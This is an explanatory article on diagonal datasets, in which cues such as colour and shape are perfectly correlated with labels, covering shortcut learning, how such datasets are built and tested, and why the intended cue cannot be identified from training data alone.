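# Diagonal datasets: training data in which several cues are perfectly correlated

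## What a diagonal dataset is

A diagonal dataset is a set of labelled training examples in which two or more features of the input, such as colour and shape, always change together. Machine learning researchers use these datasets to study how a neural network comes to rely on one feature when several would work equally well. A neural network is a program with many adjustable values, which training tunes until the program's answers match the labels. Research on diagonal datasets is part of the study of generalisation, which is about whether a rule that fits the training examples still gives the right answers on new inputs.

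A network might be trained to sort pictures into three classes. In the training pictures, class 1 is always a red circle, class 2 a green triangle and class 3 a blue square. Other features, such as the object's position in the frame, vary, but each colour always appears with the same shape. The class number given with each picture is its label. A cue is any feature of the input from which a model can predict the label, so colour and shape are both cues.

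All the pictures one could make from these colours and shapes fit into a grid with a column for each colour and a row for each shape. Only three of the nine cells contain training pictures, and those three run down the diagonal from top left to bottom right. In each of the other six cells, colour and shape point to different classes:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | training pictures, class 1 | colour: 2, shape: 1 | colour: 3, shape: 1 |
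| Triangle | colour: 1, shape: 2 | training pictures, class 2 | colour: 3, shape: 2 |
| Square | colour: 1, shape: 3 | colour: 2, shape: 3 | training pictures, class 3 |

The order of the rows is arbitrary. If each row and each column has exactly one full cell, we can reorder the rows to put the full cells on the diagonal, whichever colour goes with each shape.

A network can classify every training picture correctly using only colour or only shape. To find out which cue a trained network uses, one has to test it on a picture from an empty cell. If it puts a blue triangle in class 3, it used colour, and if it puts it in class 2, it used shape. Such a picture is an off-diagonal example, meaning an input in which at least two of the cues point to different labels. The same test works with more cues. If the circles are also small, the triangles medium and the squares large, the grid becomes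 a cube of 27 cells, and the training pictures still fill only three of them. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021), the paper that gave the diagonal dataset its name, uses a small blue triangle as its example. A network that puts this picture in class 1 is using size, while class 2 indicates shape and class 3 indicates colour.

The people who deploy the network normally want it to follow one particular rule on such inputs, and that rule is the deployment task. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) defines a diagonal dataset as one whose cues are perfectly correlated, so that any of them is enough for 100% training accuracy and nobody can infer the deployment task from the labels. It calls training data "underspecified" when several rules fit it equally well.

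### Cows on grass, drains in lungs

The usual way to test a model is to split one collection of examples at random, train on one part and test on the rest. Both parts then come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of input is equally common in both and has the same labels. In the toy example, the test set would contain more red circles, green triangles and blue squares, so a colour rule and a shape rule would both score 100%. The two rules differ only out of distribution, on inputs from a source that combines the cues differently. Out-of-distribution generalisation is success on such inputs.

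The standard example is a model that recognises cows by detecting grass, which can work well because most photographs of cows show them on grass. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe how the network fails when the cow stands on a beach. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails under other conditions. Using grass to recognise cows is a shortcut that relies on a spurious correlation, one that holds in training but breaks down in use. Geirhos and colleagues take the example from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* by Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), who worked with camera traps, the automatic cameras ecologists use to photograph wildlife. Their systems learned to recognise animals at a handful of locations but did poorly at new ones.

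The medical example concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors commonly treat by putting a drain into the chest. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined an existing network for reading chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and found that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set for a drain, and 80% had one. The network reached an AUC of 0.94 on those cases and 0.77 on the rest. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The gap was not visible in the overall AUC of 0.87. Since the drain is the treatment, the network did worst on untreated patients, who can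 die of the condition and would benefit most from a diagnosis.

This shortcut has persisted across several model architectures. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite earlier work in which six models trained on images and text all did better on X-rays with drains. In their own experiment with one of the six, MedCLIP, the gap was much smaller, 0.840 against 0.812. They also found X-rays where the automatic annotation had missed a visible drain, so the small gap is weak evidence either way.

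In both of these cases everyone knows which cue is the wrong one. In the toy grid, neither colour nor shape is a shortcut until somebody decides what the classifier is for. If the user wants to sort by colour, shape is the cue that will fail. Geirhos and colleagues have a similar example, in which a small network learns to tell stars from moons. The stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, the moons appear in the other two corners, and the moons are also smaller. Shape, location or a count of white pixels would each solve the task. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the objects moved. Geirhos and colleagues describe the intended rule as "clearly in the eye of the beholder", though most people would have meant shape.

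### Perfect and strong correlation

The correlations in the cow and drain examples are strong but not perfect, so neither dataset is diagonal. Some photographs show cows on beaches, and a fifth of the collapsed lungs in the 2019 study had no drain. The share without a drain was larger, 973 of 2,665, in the test images that Pedersen and colleagues used. These exceptions matter more than you would expect from their number.

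Suppose that 5 in every 100 training pictures in the toy example come from off-diagonal cells and carry the label that matches their shape. A colour rule then gets at most 95% of the training set right, while a shape rule gets all of it. Training reduces error, so it favours the shape rule. Without the off-diagonal pictures, both rules get 100%, and adding more red circles, however many, would not break the tie. The conflict share, usually written ρ, is the fraction of training examples that are off-diagonal. Mucsányi and colleagues note that researchers choose ρ when they set up an experiment, and that the problem gets harder as ρ falls and has no solution at ρ = 0, the diagonal case.

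Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues (2021), in *DiagViB-6*, measured how much a few exceptions to a perfect correlation change what a network learns. They generated pictures of handwritten digits with six independently adjustable properties, including hue, shape and texture, and trained networks on 43,740 pictures at a time. In one experiment, a standard image network, ResNet18, had to identify the digit's shape when each of three shapes always came in its own hue. Its accuracy on off-diagonal test pictures was 0. Guessing would have scored a third, so the network was consistently relying on hue. When 5% of the training pictures (about 2,200) broke the pairing, accuracy on the same kind of test rose to 0.98. Exceptions were less effective for texture, the property the network found hardest to recognise. The network could still rely on other properties instead of texture when 10% or more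 of the pictures broke the pairing.

An older and simpler experiment supports the same conclusion. Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, made tiny black-and-white images in three classes. Each image contained a scatter of dots and three small symbols, each a plus sign or a cross. Either the arrangement of the dots or the combination of symbols was enough to identify the class. A network trained on both cues later scored 96% on images with only the dots and 33%, which is chance, on images with only the symbols. An identical network trained only on the symbols reached 100%, so the first network could have learned them. When Wolnitza and Dellen gave 23% of the training images the wrong dot pattern, the network's score rose to 85% on symbols alone and fell to 77% on dots alone.

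The change can be more gradual than it appears from these figures. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports tests with four classes in which an image's texture matched its class with a set probability. Accuracy on images with conflicting cues was 0.814 when that probability was 0.25, the chance level, and 0.026 when it was 1.00. On CIFAR-10 photographs, most models did steadily worse on conflicting images as the match became more reliable. The number of exceptions needed therefore depends on the cues and the model, but it is always more than zero.

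A dataset can also be diagonal for only one class. Eulig and colleagues give the example of a collection in which school buses are always yellow and other vehicles come in every colour except yellow. The other vehicles show that colour is a poor guide to shape, so a network might learn to recognise a red bus by its shape. To test this, the researchers let two of their three classes vary freely between two values of the second property and tied the third class to a single value. For most properties, accuracy on the tied class was no better than with a fully diagonal training set. The overall correlation in a dataset can therefore look harmless even when one class has no exceptions.

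### Where the idea and the name come from

Scimeca and colleagues modelled their experiment on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a standard neuropsychological test. David Grant and Esta Berg developed it, according to *Cognitive network reconstruction in individuals who use opioids*. *Attention/Working Memory and Executive Function in Parkinson's Disease* reports that the test dates from 1948 and was first used with healthy adults, but that clinicians now use it mainly with patients. Four stimulus cards show one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. The person taking the test has to match further cards to these four by a rule that the examiner keeps secret. In an example from *The Influence of Second Language (L2) Proficiency on Cognitive Control*, a card with one green cross matches the green stars by colour, the yellow crosses by shape and the red triangle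 by number. The examiner says only "correct" or "incorrect" and, after ten correct answers in a row, changes the rule without warning.

The four stimulus cards are a diagonal dataset with three cues. The green cross is an off-diagonal example, and the examiner's verdict on it reveals the rule. A network trained on a diagonal dataset gets the equivalent of the four stimulus cards, without a verdict on any other card.

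Several groups had arrived at much the same design before it had this name. Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2019), in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, defined a setting called cross-bias generalisation. In their example, the training images show frogs in swamps and birds in the sky, and the test images show frogs in the sky and birds in swamps. They distinguished this from cross-domain generalisation, where the test includes a background that was absent from training, such as the indoors. Off-diagonal examples test cross-bias generalisation, since a blue triangle has a familiar colour and a familiar shape, and only the combination is new. But Bahng and colleagues decide beforehand which cue counts, whereas a diagonal dataset by itself doesn't specify this. They treat the animal as the signal and the background as the bias, because a frog that moves to the desert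 is still a frog.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made 100,000 pictures from ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and sampled training sets in which two of these features matched with a chosen probability, up to 1. They then measured how well a linear read-out could recover each feature from the trained networks' internal activity. When two features predicted the label perfectly, one was always much easier to recover than the other. Eulig and colleagues included the fully diagonal case in their benchmark as "zero generalization opportunities". Scimeca and colleagues acknowledge all three precursors and add a study devoted to the choice of cue. They took the word "diagonal" from the position of the training examples in the grid.

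A diagonal dataset is useful for studying which cue a network prefers when all of them predict the label equally well. Someone building a product would instead collect examples that break the correlation, such as green circles. In ordinary data, many things can push a network towards one cue. Scimeca and colleagues point out that one cue may correlate more closely with the label than another, or may work well on the largest class. If a network trained on farm photographs relies on grass, it is hard to tell whether grass was the better predictor in those photographs or just easier to detect. Hermann and Lampinen used synthetic images because nobody can set the relation between features and labels in a collection of natural photographs such as ImageNet.

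A diagonal dataset removes these explanations by construction, because every cue has the same number of values and predicts the label perfectly. If networks with different random starting values keep ending up with colour, the label statistics cannot be the reason. The remaining explanation is the learner's architecture, its training procedure, and what these make easy to extract from an image. Cues that predict the label equally well can still differ in other ways. For example, a colour may fill a whole object while a shape shows only at its outline. Wolnitza and Dellen guarded against one such difference by drawing both of their cues with exactly 27 pixels, and their network still learned the dots and ignored the symbols.

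## Building a diagonal dataset and testing which cue a model uses

Any collection of examples can supply a diagonal dataset if it has labels for several features and contains every combination of their values. The features don't have to be independent of each other, or even ones that people would have a name for. Scimeca and colleagues give a general procedure:

1. Choose the cues to compare. Call their number K.
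2. Reduce every cue to the same number of values, L. The cue with the fewest values sets L, and the others lose their surplus values. Cut a continuous cue, such as age or angle, into L ranges with equal numbers of examples.
3. Match the values up so that each class has its own value of every cue, and keep only the L cells of the grid where all the values match. These cells supply the training set.
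4. Let every other known feature vary at random within those cells.
5. Build the test set from all Lᴷ cells of the grid. Include new pictures from the L training cells, because a network that fails on those has not learned any of the cues properly.

Step 3 can be done in more than one way. Three colours can be matched with three shapes in six ways, and K cues with L values each can be matched in (L!)ᴷ⁻¹ ways. The choice of matching could affect the result if, say, red is easier to detect than blue, so more than one is worth trying. Hermann and Lampinen drew their pairings at random.

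To put this formally, number the values of each cue from 1 to L according to their class. A cell c is then a list of K numbers, c₁ for the first cue, c₂ for the second and so on, and X(c) is a random picture from that cell. The task of recognising cue k, written Dₖ, and the diagonal dataset, D_diag, are two ways of drawing labelled pictures:

- **Dₖ:** pick one of the Lᴷ cells, all equally likely, draw a picture X(c) and label it cₖ.
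- **D_diag:** pick a number i from 1 to L, all equally likely, draw a picture from the cell (i, i, …, i) and label it i.

The single-cue tasks share the same pictures and differ only in the labels. A blue triangle has label 3 in the colour task and label 2 in the shape task. On the diagonal, a picture has the same label in all K tasks, so D_diag is the same for every task.

The main example uses *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017), a set of computer-drawn images that show a white shape on a black background in every combination of 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 orientations and 32 × 32 positions, 737,280 images in all. Scimeca and colleagues produced each image in white, red, green and blue, for a total of 2,949,120, and used colour, shape, size and orientation as cues. Position is not a cue, so it varies freely. There are only three shapes, so L is 3 for each cue, and one colour and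 three sizes are left out. The resulting grid has 3⁴ = 81 cells, and the training data come from only 3 of them.

Even a dataset this simple needed a correction. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so two identical pictures could have different orientation values, and no network could tell them apart. Scimeca and colleagues gave such orientations a single value. (The small blue triangle from their illustration is not in the data, incidentally. Their paper lists triangles, but the dataset's own page lists squares, ellipses and hearts.)

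### Faces, composites and pruned datasets

Filling all 81 cells is easy when a program draws the pictures, but harder with photographs. Scimeca and colleagues also used UTKFace, a collection of face photographs annotated for age, gender and ethnicity. By their count it has 33,488 images, with ages from 0 to 116. The annotations distinguish two genders, so L is 2, and the dataset can use only two of the five ethnic categories and two age ranges. One class might then consist of older men from one ethnic group and the other of younger women from another. The other features of a photographed face can't be randomised, so if long hair is more common among the women in the collection, hair length also becomes a cue to the class.

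Another approach is to combine two pictures in one image. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) placed a handwritten digit from MNIST and a small photograph from CIFAR-10 one above the other. One class always pairs a zero with a car, and the other always pairs a one with a truck. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Because the two cues occupy separate pixels, a researcher can swap one without changing the other. Shah and colleagues also got similar results with other pairs of classes.

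The same method works with four pictures in a two-by-two collage. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) tested their method on a set of such collages, which Damien Teney's group had made earlier from digits, house numbers, clothing and CIFAR photographs. The original version shrinks each picture to 8 × 8 pixels. Lee and colleagues list an upper bound on accuracy for each quarter, including 99.7% for the digits and 68.7% for the photographs. Some cues are therefore harder to recognize in the images than others, even though all four match the labels equally well. One can find the upper bound for a cue by training a separate network on Dₖ, where only that cue predicts the label.

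The last approach is to delete the exceptions from an existing dataset. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on an ocean or lake and 95% of landbirds in a forest. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. (Lee and colleagues swap the bird names in these counts, but Sagawa and colleagues give waterbirds on land as the smallest group, with 56 images.) Lee and colleagues deleted the 240 images with mismatched backgrounds and called the result Waterbirds-CC, for "complete correlation". The original validation and test sets contain all four groups, so Lee and colleagues needed no new pictures for testing.

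They did the same with CelebA, a set of over 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 annotations each, by choosing pairs of annotations such as an open mouth and lipstick. Their text version, MultiNLI-CC, shows why step 2 requires the cues to have equal numbers of values. Each sentence pair in MultiNLI is labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The other cue is whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "never". Negation is either present or absent, so it can identify contradictions but can't tell the other two labels apart. Such a dataset has no exceptions to the correlation, but it isn't strictly diagonal.

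| Dataset | Cues | Values per cue | Cells used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dSprites | colour, shape, size, orientation | 3 | 3 of 81 |
| UTKFace | age, gender, ethnicity | 2 | 2 of 8 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | digit, photograph | 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Four-picture collages | digit, house number, clothing, photograph | 2 | 2 of 16 |
| Waterbirds-CC | bird, background | 2 | 2 of 4 |

### Cue accuracy

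After training, the network f classifies test pictures from the whole grid. The researcher then marks the same answers K times, each time using the labels of a different single-cue task. Cue accuracy is the share of answers that match a given cue, with every cell counting equally:

accₖ(f) = (1 / Lᴷ) × the sum, over all cells c, of Pr[ f(X(c)) = cₖ ]

Scimeca and colleagues call this "unbiased accuracy". The exponent in their paper's formula is misprinted as a lower-case k (the cue's index) instead of a capital K (the number of cues). The divisor must be the number of cells, because otherwise a perfect score would be above 1 for every cue but the last.

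Cue accuracy for cue k equals 1 exactly when the network follows that cue in every cell, and its accuracy on every other cue is then 1/L.

The proof starts from the fact that cue accuracy is an average of Lᴷ probabilities. None can exceed 1, so the average is 1 only if all of them are. A network with accuracy 1 for cue k therefore always answers cₖ, and its answer matches another cue m only in cells where cₘ = cₖ. The cues other than m have Lᴷ⁻¹ possible combinations of values, and for each combination exactly one of the L values of cₘ equals cₖ. The answers therefore match cue m in Lᴷ⁻¹ of the Lᴷ cells, so the accuracy for cue m is 1/L.

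So no network can score 100% on two cues. Scimeca and colleagues trained three kinds of network on coloured dSprites. Two of them, a plain feed-forward network and a vision transformer, came close to the ideal case, scoring nearly 100% on colour and about 33.3% on each of the other cues.

That 33.3% comes from cells where shape and colour happen to agree, so it doesn't mean the network partly learned shape. A network that guesses, or that puts every picture in class 1, would also score 1/L on every cue. A score of 1/L therefore means little without the other scores.

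The figure also depends on which cells are in the test. When there are two cues, they agree only in the diagonal cells. If the test leaves those out, a network that follows colour perfectly scores 0 on shape, as the ResNet18 did in the digit experiment by Eulig and colleagues. With three cues of three values, shape and colour still agree in 6 of the 24 off-diagonal cells, so the same network would score 1/4. Two papers can therefore report 0 and 33.3% for the same behaviour.

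Accuracy far below chance is strong evidence that a network is using the wrong cue. Lee and colleagues trained an ordinary network on Waterbirds-CC, and it classified only 7.0% of the pictures correctly in its worst combination of bird and background. Guessing would have given 50%, so the network was probably following the background.

A single answer can show which cue the network uses if each cue points to a different class, as with the small blue triangle. Only 6 of the 27 cells in that three-cue grid have this property. In 18 others, two cues agree, so if the network puts a small blue circle in class 1, it could be using either size or shape. With more cues than classes, no picture can separate them all. Coloured dSprites has four cues but only three classes, so at least two cues always agree and the researcher has to combine answers from several cells. Testing many pictures from the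 same cell also helps, since any one answer might be a mistake.

### Mixed cues, missing cues and uneven classes

The third network in the dSprites experiment, a ResNet20, also favoured colour but picked up some of the other cues. Cue accuracy can show that a network mixes cues, but not how. Suppose a network in the two-cue toy grid uses colour for red and green objects and shape for blue ones. It matches colour in 7 of the 9 cells and shape in 5. A network that chooses at random when the cues conflict, using colour two thirds of the time, would get the same scores on average. The two would differ on blue triangles, which the first would always classify by shape and the second would usually classify by colour. A table of the answers in each cell would show this difference.

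An unlabelled cue is a bigger problem. On UTKFace, the networks classified new diagonal faces almost perfectly, but none of the three cue accuracies was high enough to explain that. Scimeca and colleagues took this as a sign that the networks were also using some unlabelled feature of the faces.

Low scores on every listed cue don't establish that the network uses an unlisted one, since mixing the listed cues could also produce them. A network that took a majority vote of age, gender and ethnicity would classify every diagonal face correctly but score only 0.75 on each cue. Comparing faces from the same cell can separate the two explanations. If the network uses only the three listed cues and reads them correctly, it should give all of these faces the same answer. If it also uses hair length, its answers will vary with hair length.

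When a dataset has two listed cues, a network's use of a third is easier to detect with three classes than with two. With three classes, a network might put a red triangle in class 3, which matches neither its colour nor its shape, so the answer is either an error or evidence of another cue. With two classes, as in MNIST-CIFAR and Waterbirds-CC, every possible answer matches one of the listed cues when they disagree, so a network that relied on a third cue would look as if it were mixing those two.

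Uneven class counts also make it harder to tell which cue a network uses. The formal definition of D_diag makes all classes equally common, but 77% of the images in Waterbirds-CC show landbirds. A network might use the background, or it might default to "landbird" in uncertain cases. The two off-diagonal cells distinguish these possibilities. A network that uses the background labels a waterbird in a forest as a landbird and a landbird on a lake as a waterbird, while one that defaults to the more common class labels both as landbirds. Keeping only 1,057 images of each class would remove the imbalance but discard about half the training data.

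The test should also give equal weight to each combination of bird and background. Sagawa and colleagues report average accuracy on Waterbirds with each combination weighted by its share of the training set. An ordinary network scored 97.3% by that measure, but its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination where it did worst, was 60.0%. The two conflicting combinations are absent from the Waterbirds-CC training set, so the same weighting would give them zero weight, and a network that classified by background would look perfect.

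### Altering or removing one cue

Measuring cue accuracy requires pictures from the whole grid and labels for every cue. Without these, a researcher can edit one cue in the existing test pictures and see whether the network's answers change. Mucsányi and colleagues describe two versions of this test. The first alters or removes the cue that should matter. If accuracy hardly drops, the network must be relying on something else, though the test doesn't show what. The second alters a cue that shouldn't matter. If accuracy drops sharply, the network was using that cue.

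Photographs of skateboards, for example, usually have a person in them. To test whether a network relies on the person, one can erase the person, fill the gap with plausible background and see how far the score for "skateboard" falls. This requires an outline of the person and a good program for filling in images. For text, Mucsányi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reversed the opinion in reviews by changing a few words, such as by adding a hint of sarcasm. A classifier that relies only on which words occur would miss many of these changes.

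Removing a cue can give contradictory results that replacing it avoids. Suppose a network has learned both colour and shape and can recognise a class from either one. If we remove the shape, the network still gets the right answer from the colour, which suggests that it relies on the wrong cue. If we remove the colour, it still gets the right answer from the shape, which suggests that nothing is wrong. Replacing the colour with that of another class avoids this contradiction because the two cues then indicate different classes, and the network's answer can match only one of them. Replacement also keeps the picture inside the grid of colour and shape combinations. A grey triangle may be the first grey object the network has seen, and the network might misclassify it for that reason alone.

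Any edit can leave traces, and a crude one may lower accuracy because the picture looks strange. Mucsányi and colleagues mention two ways to change an object's texture: pasting a new texture inside its outline, or using style transfer, which repaints the whole picture in the manner of another image. They note that style transfer makes a less abrupt change. A simple control is to make the same kind of edit without changing the cue, such as moving a bird from one lake to another. If accuracy falls as much as it does when the bird is moved to a forest, the editing caused the drop. In Waterbirds, every picture is made by pasting a cut-out bird onto a background, so the pasting itself can't reveal the class. But a sloppy outline can leave a rim of the original lake around a duck.

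Cues are easy to replace cleanly in composite images. Shah and colleagues measured randomised accuracy by replacing one part of each test image with the same part of a randomly chosen image. If accuracy falls to chance, the network depends on the replaced part, and if accuracy doesn't change, the network ignores it. With two cues and balanced classes, randomised accuracy is the same as cue accuracy. For example, when the digits in MNIST-CIFAR are randomised, each image keeps the photograph that matches its label, and the images cover all four cells evenly, so the result is the cue accuracy of the photograph. With three or more cues, the two measures differ because the parts that weren't replaced remain correlated with each other.

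Shah and colleagues also compared the network's raw scores before and after swapping the photographs, since a cue can change a network's confidence without changing its answer. The swap had almost no effect on the scores. Like Wolnitza and Dellen, they checked that the ignored cue was learnable, and a network called GoogLeNet told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy without the digits.

A linear read-out can detect a cue inside a network, but detecting the cue doesn't prove that the network uses it. Hermann and Lampinen recovered colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an image network. Because it had no training, the network wasn't yet using colour to classify anything.

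Grad-CAM marks the regions of an image that contributed most to an answer. Lee and colleagues applied it to two classifiers that gave the same answer to a training image from MNIST-CIFAR. It highlighted the digit for one and the photograph for the other, so they could tell the classifiers apart without off-diagonal images. This works because the cues are in different parts of the image. The colour and shape of a red circle cover the same pixels, so Grad-CAM is unlikely to show which one a model uses.

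### Finding shortcuts that nobody listed

Each editing test starts with a cue that someone thought of. Mucsányi and colleagues would prefer a method that lists every cue a model uses, so that people could review the list and reject the bad ones, but they write that no general technique for this exists. The alternative they describe is to test suspected cues one at a time, which doesn't guarantee finding every cue the model uses.

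More recent tools automate part of the search. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes one for text classifiers. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The system keeps the patterns that are statistically associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. To check whether the classifier uses a pattern, the system has one language model rewrite texts to remove it while preserving the meaning, and a second confirm that the meaning is intact. It then measures how much the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

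On MultiNLI, UNMASK found ten patterns, including known ones such as negation words in contradictions. Its check showed that BERT, a language model from 2018, relied on nine of them and RoBERTa, a later relative, on six. One pattern pairs "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of the associated label were about ten times as high when this pattern was present, but neither model relied on it enough to meet the test's threshold. A strong correlation in the data therefore doesn't establish that a model uses the cue, so the editing step is needed to test whether it does.

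The method can only find patterns that can be written as a short program, which leaves out style and topic. An edit that removes one pattern may also change other things, and the system usually removes several patterns together when they occur in the same text. The measured effect is therefore an upper limit for each pattern. The rewriting seems fairly reliable, since 94 of 100 accepted edits kept the correct label in a manual check.

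On a diagonal dataset, however, UNMASK would have problems before it reached the editing step. An optional filter discards any pattern that occurs in nearly all examples of a class, on the assumption that the pattern is part of the class's definition, so it would discard every cue. The next step checks whether the classifier misclassifies training examples that contain the pattern but have a different label, and a diagonal dataset has no such examples. SpurLens, a 2025 tool for models that process images, would have a similar problem. As Ravuru and Srivastava describe it, SpurLens compares accuracy on inputs that happen to contain a cue with accuracy on inputs that don't, and in a diagonal dataset no class has both kinds.

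The editing step could still work, because it creates its own off-diagonal examples. But a judge has to decide whether the old label still fits each edited text. A language model can do this for MultiNLI because it can already recognize contradictions. For a class of red circles, the judge would first have to be told whether the class is defined by color or shape.

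## Why training on a diagonal dataset cannot identify the cue that deployment needs

A judge can't relabel an edited red circle without being told whether colour or shape defines the class. Every learning algorithm needs the same information, and a diagonal dataset doesn't contain it.

Suppose two companies want a classifier for the coloured shapes. The first wants to sort by colour and the second by shape, but both have pictures only from the three diagonal cells.

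1. Each company labels its pictures by its own rule. On the diagonal, the two rules give the same labels.
2. The two companies therefore have the same training set.
3. A learning algorithm takes a training set, and usually some random numbers such as starting weights, and returns a model. Since the training sets are the same, each possible model is as likely to go to the first company as to the second.
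4. The first company wants a blue triangle in class 3 and the second wants it in class 2. Any model that satisfies one company on this picture fails the other.

Mucsányi and colleagues compare the development of a model to a closed physical system. The system contains a dataset, its annotations, the developers' knowledge and an inductive bias (a built-in preference for some rules over others). Training can't add information to this system. People choose the deployment task, so if none of the four parts reflects their choice, the finished model can match it only by luck.

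Scimeca and colleagues express the same idea with solution sets. The solution set of a dataset, written Θ, contains every setting of a network's weights that gives zero loss on it, where loss is the measure of error that training reduces. The loss on several cells is the average of the losses in each, and none of these can be negative, so the average is zero only if every one of them is zero. The colour task covers all nine cells, including the three on the diagonal. Any weights that solve the colour task therefore also solve the diagonal dataset, and the same goes for shape:

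Θ_colour ⊂ Θ_diag,  Θ_shape ⊂ Θ_diag,  Θ_colour ∩ Θ_shape = ∅

The last statement says that no weights solve both tasks, since no network can score 100% on two cues. Training on the diagonal dataset looks for a point in Θ_diag, and both kinds of solution qualify. (This assumes a network large enough to learn either cue perfectly. For a cue that the network can't learn, the solution set is empty.)

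### What the ambiguity costs

Scimeca and colleagues stop there, but their definition of cue accuracy also gives a limit on how well one model can serve both companies. An answer can match both cues in a diagonal cell but at most one in an off-diagonal cell. With two cues of L values each, L of the L² cells are diagonal, so

acc_colour + acc_shape ≤ (1/L²) × [(L² − L) × 1 + L × 2] = 1 + 1/L

The lower of the two accuracies is at most half of this sum, which is 3/4 for L = 2 and 2/3 for L = 3. On the off-diagonal cells alone, the sum is at most 1, so the lower accuracy is at most 1/2. These limits hold for every training run, so they also hold for the average over many runs. Adding more cues to the dataset doesn't change the limit for any two of them, because any two cues still agree in 1/L of the cells.

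The same reasoning applies to inputs on which K cues all indicate different classes, such as the small blue triangle. An answer can match at most one cue, so the K accuracies add up to at most 1 and the lowest is at most 1/K.

A method can reach these limits by tossing a coin to choose between the cues whenever they conflict. With three classes, that would give each company a classifier that is right two thirds of the time, which is little use to either. A network that classifies by colour is always right for the first company but right only a third of the time for the second. A method can therefore succeed on one task, but the limits mean that no method can succeed whichever task people have in mind.

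Mucsányi and colleagues describe the worst case, in which an adversary sees which cue is hardest for the model and makes that cue the task. The second company has the same effect without malice, because it wants the model to use shape.

### How many rules fit

Colour and shape are not the only rules that fit. With two colours and two shapes, red circles might be class 1 and green triangles class 2. The training set leaves two cells open, and there are four ways to fill them:

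| Rule | Green circle | Red triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Follow colour | class 2 | class 1 |
| Follow shape | class 1 | class 2 |
| Class 2 only for green triangles | class 1 | class 1 |
| Class 1 only for red circles | class 2 | class 2 |

In general, a grid has Lᴷ cells and the training set fixes the labels of L of them. Each remaining cell can take any of L labels, so the number of rules that fit is

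L^(Lᴷ − L)

This gives 3⁶ = 729 rules for the three-by-three grid, 3²⁴ (about 2.8 × 10¹¹) for three cues of three values, and about 1.6 × 10³⁷ for coloured dSprites, which has 81 cells. In each case, only K of the rules follow a single cue throughout. The count leaves out rules that treat pictures in the same cell differently, for example according to an object's position.

Assuming that the task is to classify either by colour or by shape excludes 727 of the 729 rules. That assumption is usually sensible, but it comes from knowing what people tend to want from a classifier, not from the labels.

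### Signals that look as if they might help

Both rules bring training loss to zero, so it can't be used to tell the two tasks apart. Networks usually train on a loss that also rewards confidence, so one cue may lower it sooner than the other, but both companies would still see the same loss curve.

Held-out data from the same source cannot identify the cue that deployment needs either, for a similar reason. Lee and colleagues consider all rules whose error on the training distribution is at most a small ε. Wherever two of these rules disagree, at least one is wrong, so they can disagree on at most a fraction 2ε of data from that distribution. If both are 99% accurate, they give the same answer at least 98% of the time, even if one uses colour and the other shape. This also rules out choosing between them by cross-validation or by tuning the training settings if the scores come from diagonal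 data.

Collecting more diagonal data doesn't help either, because the combinations in which the cues disagree are still missing. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, reach a related result for data from several environments, such as different hospitals. They assume that some features have the same relation to the label everywhere, and they use a number γ to measure how much the spurious features vary between environments. When γ is zero, the right features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. In one version of their model, the sample size needed is proportional to 1/γ², so halving γ quadruples it. Their theory covers linear relations and normally distributed features, but a similar limit plausibly applies more widely. For example, if nine hospitals X-ray collapsed lungs only after inserting a drain, adding data from a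 tenth that does the same won't help a network distinguish the collapsed lung from the drain.

A larger network can represent more rules, which if anything enlarges the solution set. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that neither scaling nor naive fine-tuning easily fixes a reliance on spurious features. On a diagonal dataset, this follows from the argument about the two companies, which doesn't depend on the size of the model.

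Regularisation adds a preference to training, such as a penalty on large weights. This helps choose among the solutions, but the penalty is the same for both companies. Some training settings reduce reliance on spurious cues in ordinary datasets. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that larger training steps have this effect. However, it studies data in which the wanted feature predicts the label perfectly and the spurious one doesn't. It notes that a learner can exploit the examples where the two features conflict, but a diagonal dataset has no such examples.

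An ordinary ensemble trains several networks from different random starts and combines their answers. It is also a learning algorithm, so the same limits apply. Lee and colleagues tested a two-member ensemble on Waterbirds-CC. Its worst-group accuracy was 34.8%, better than a single network's 7.0% but still worse than guessing.

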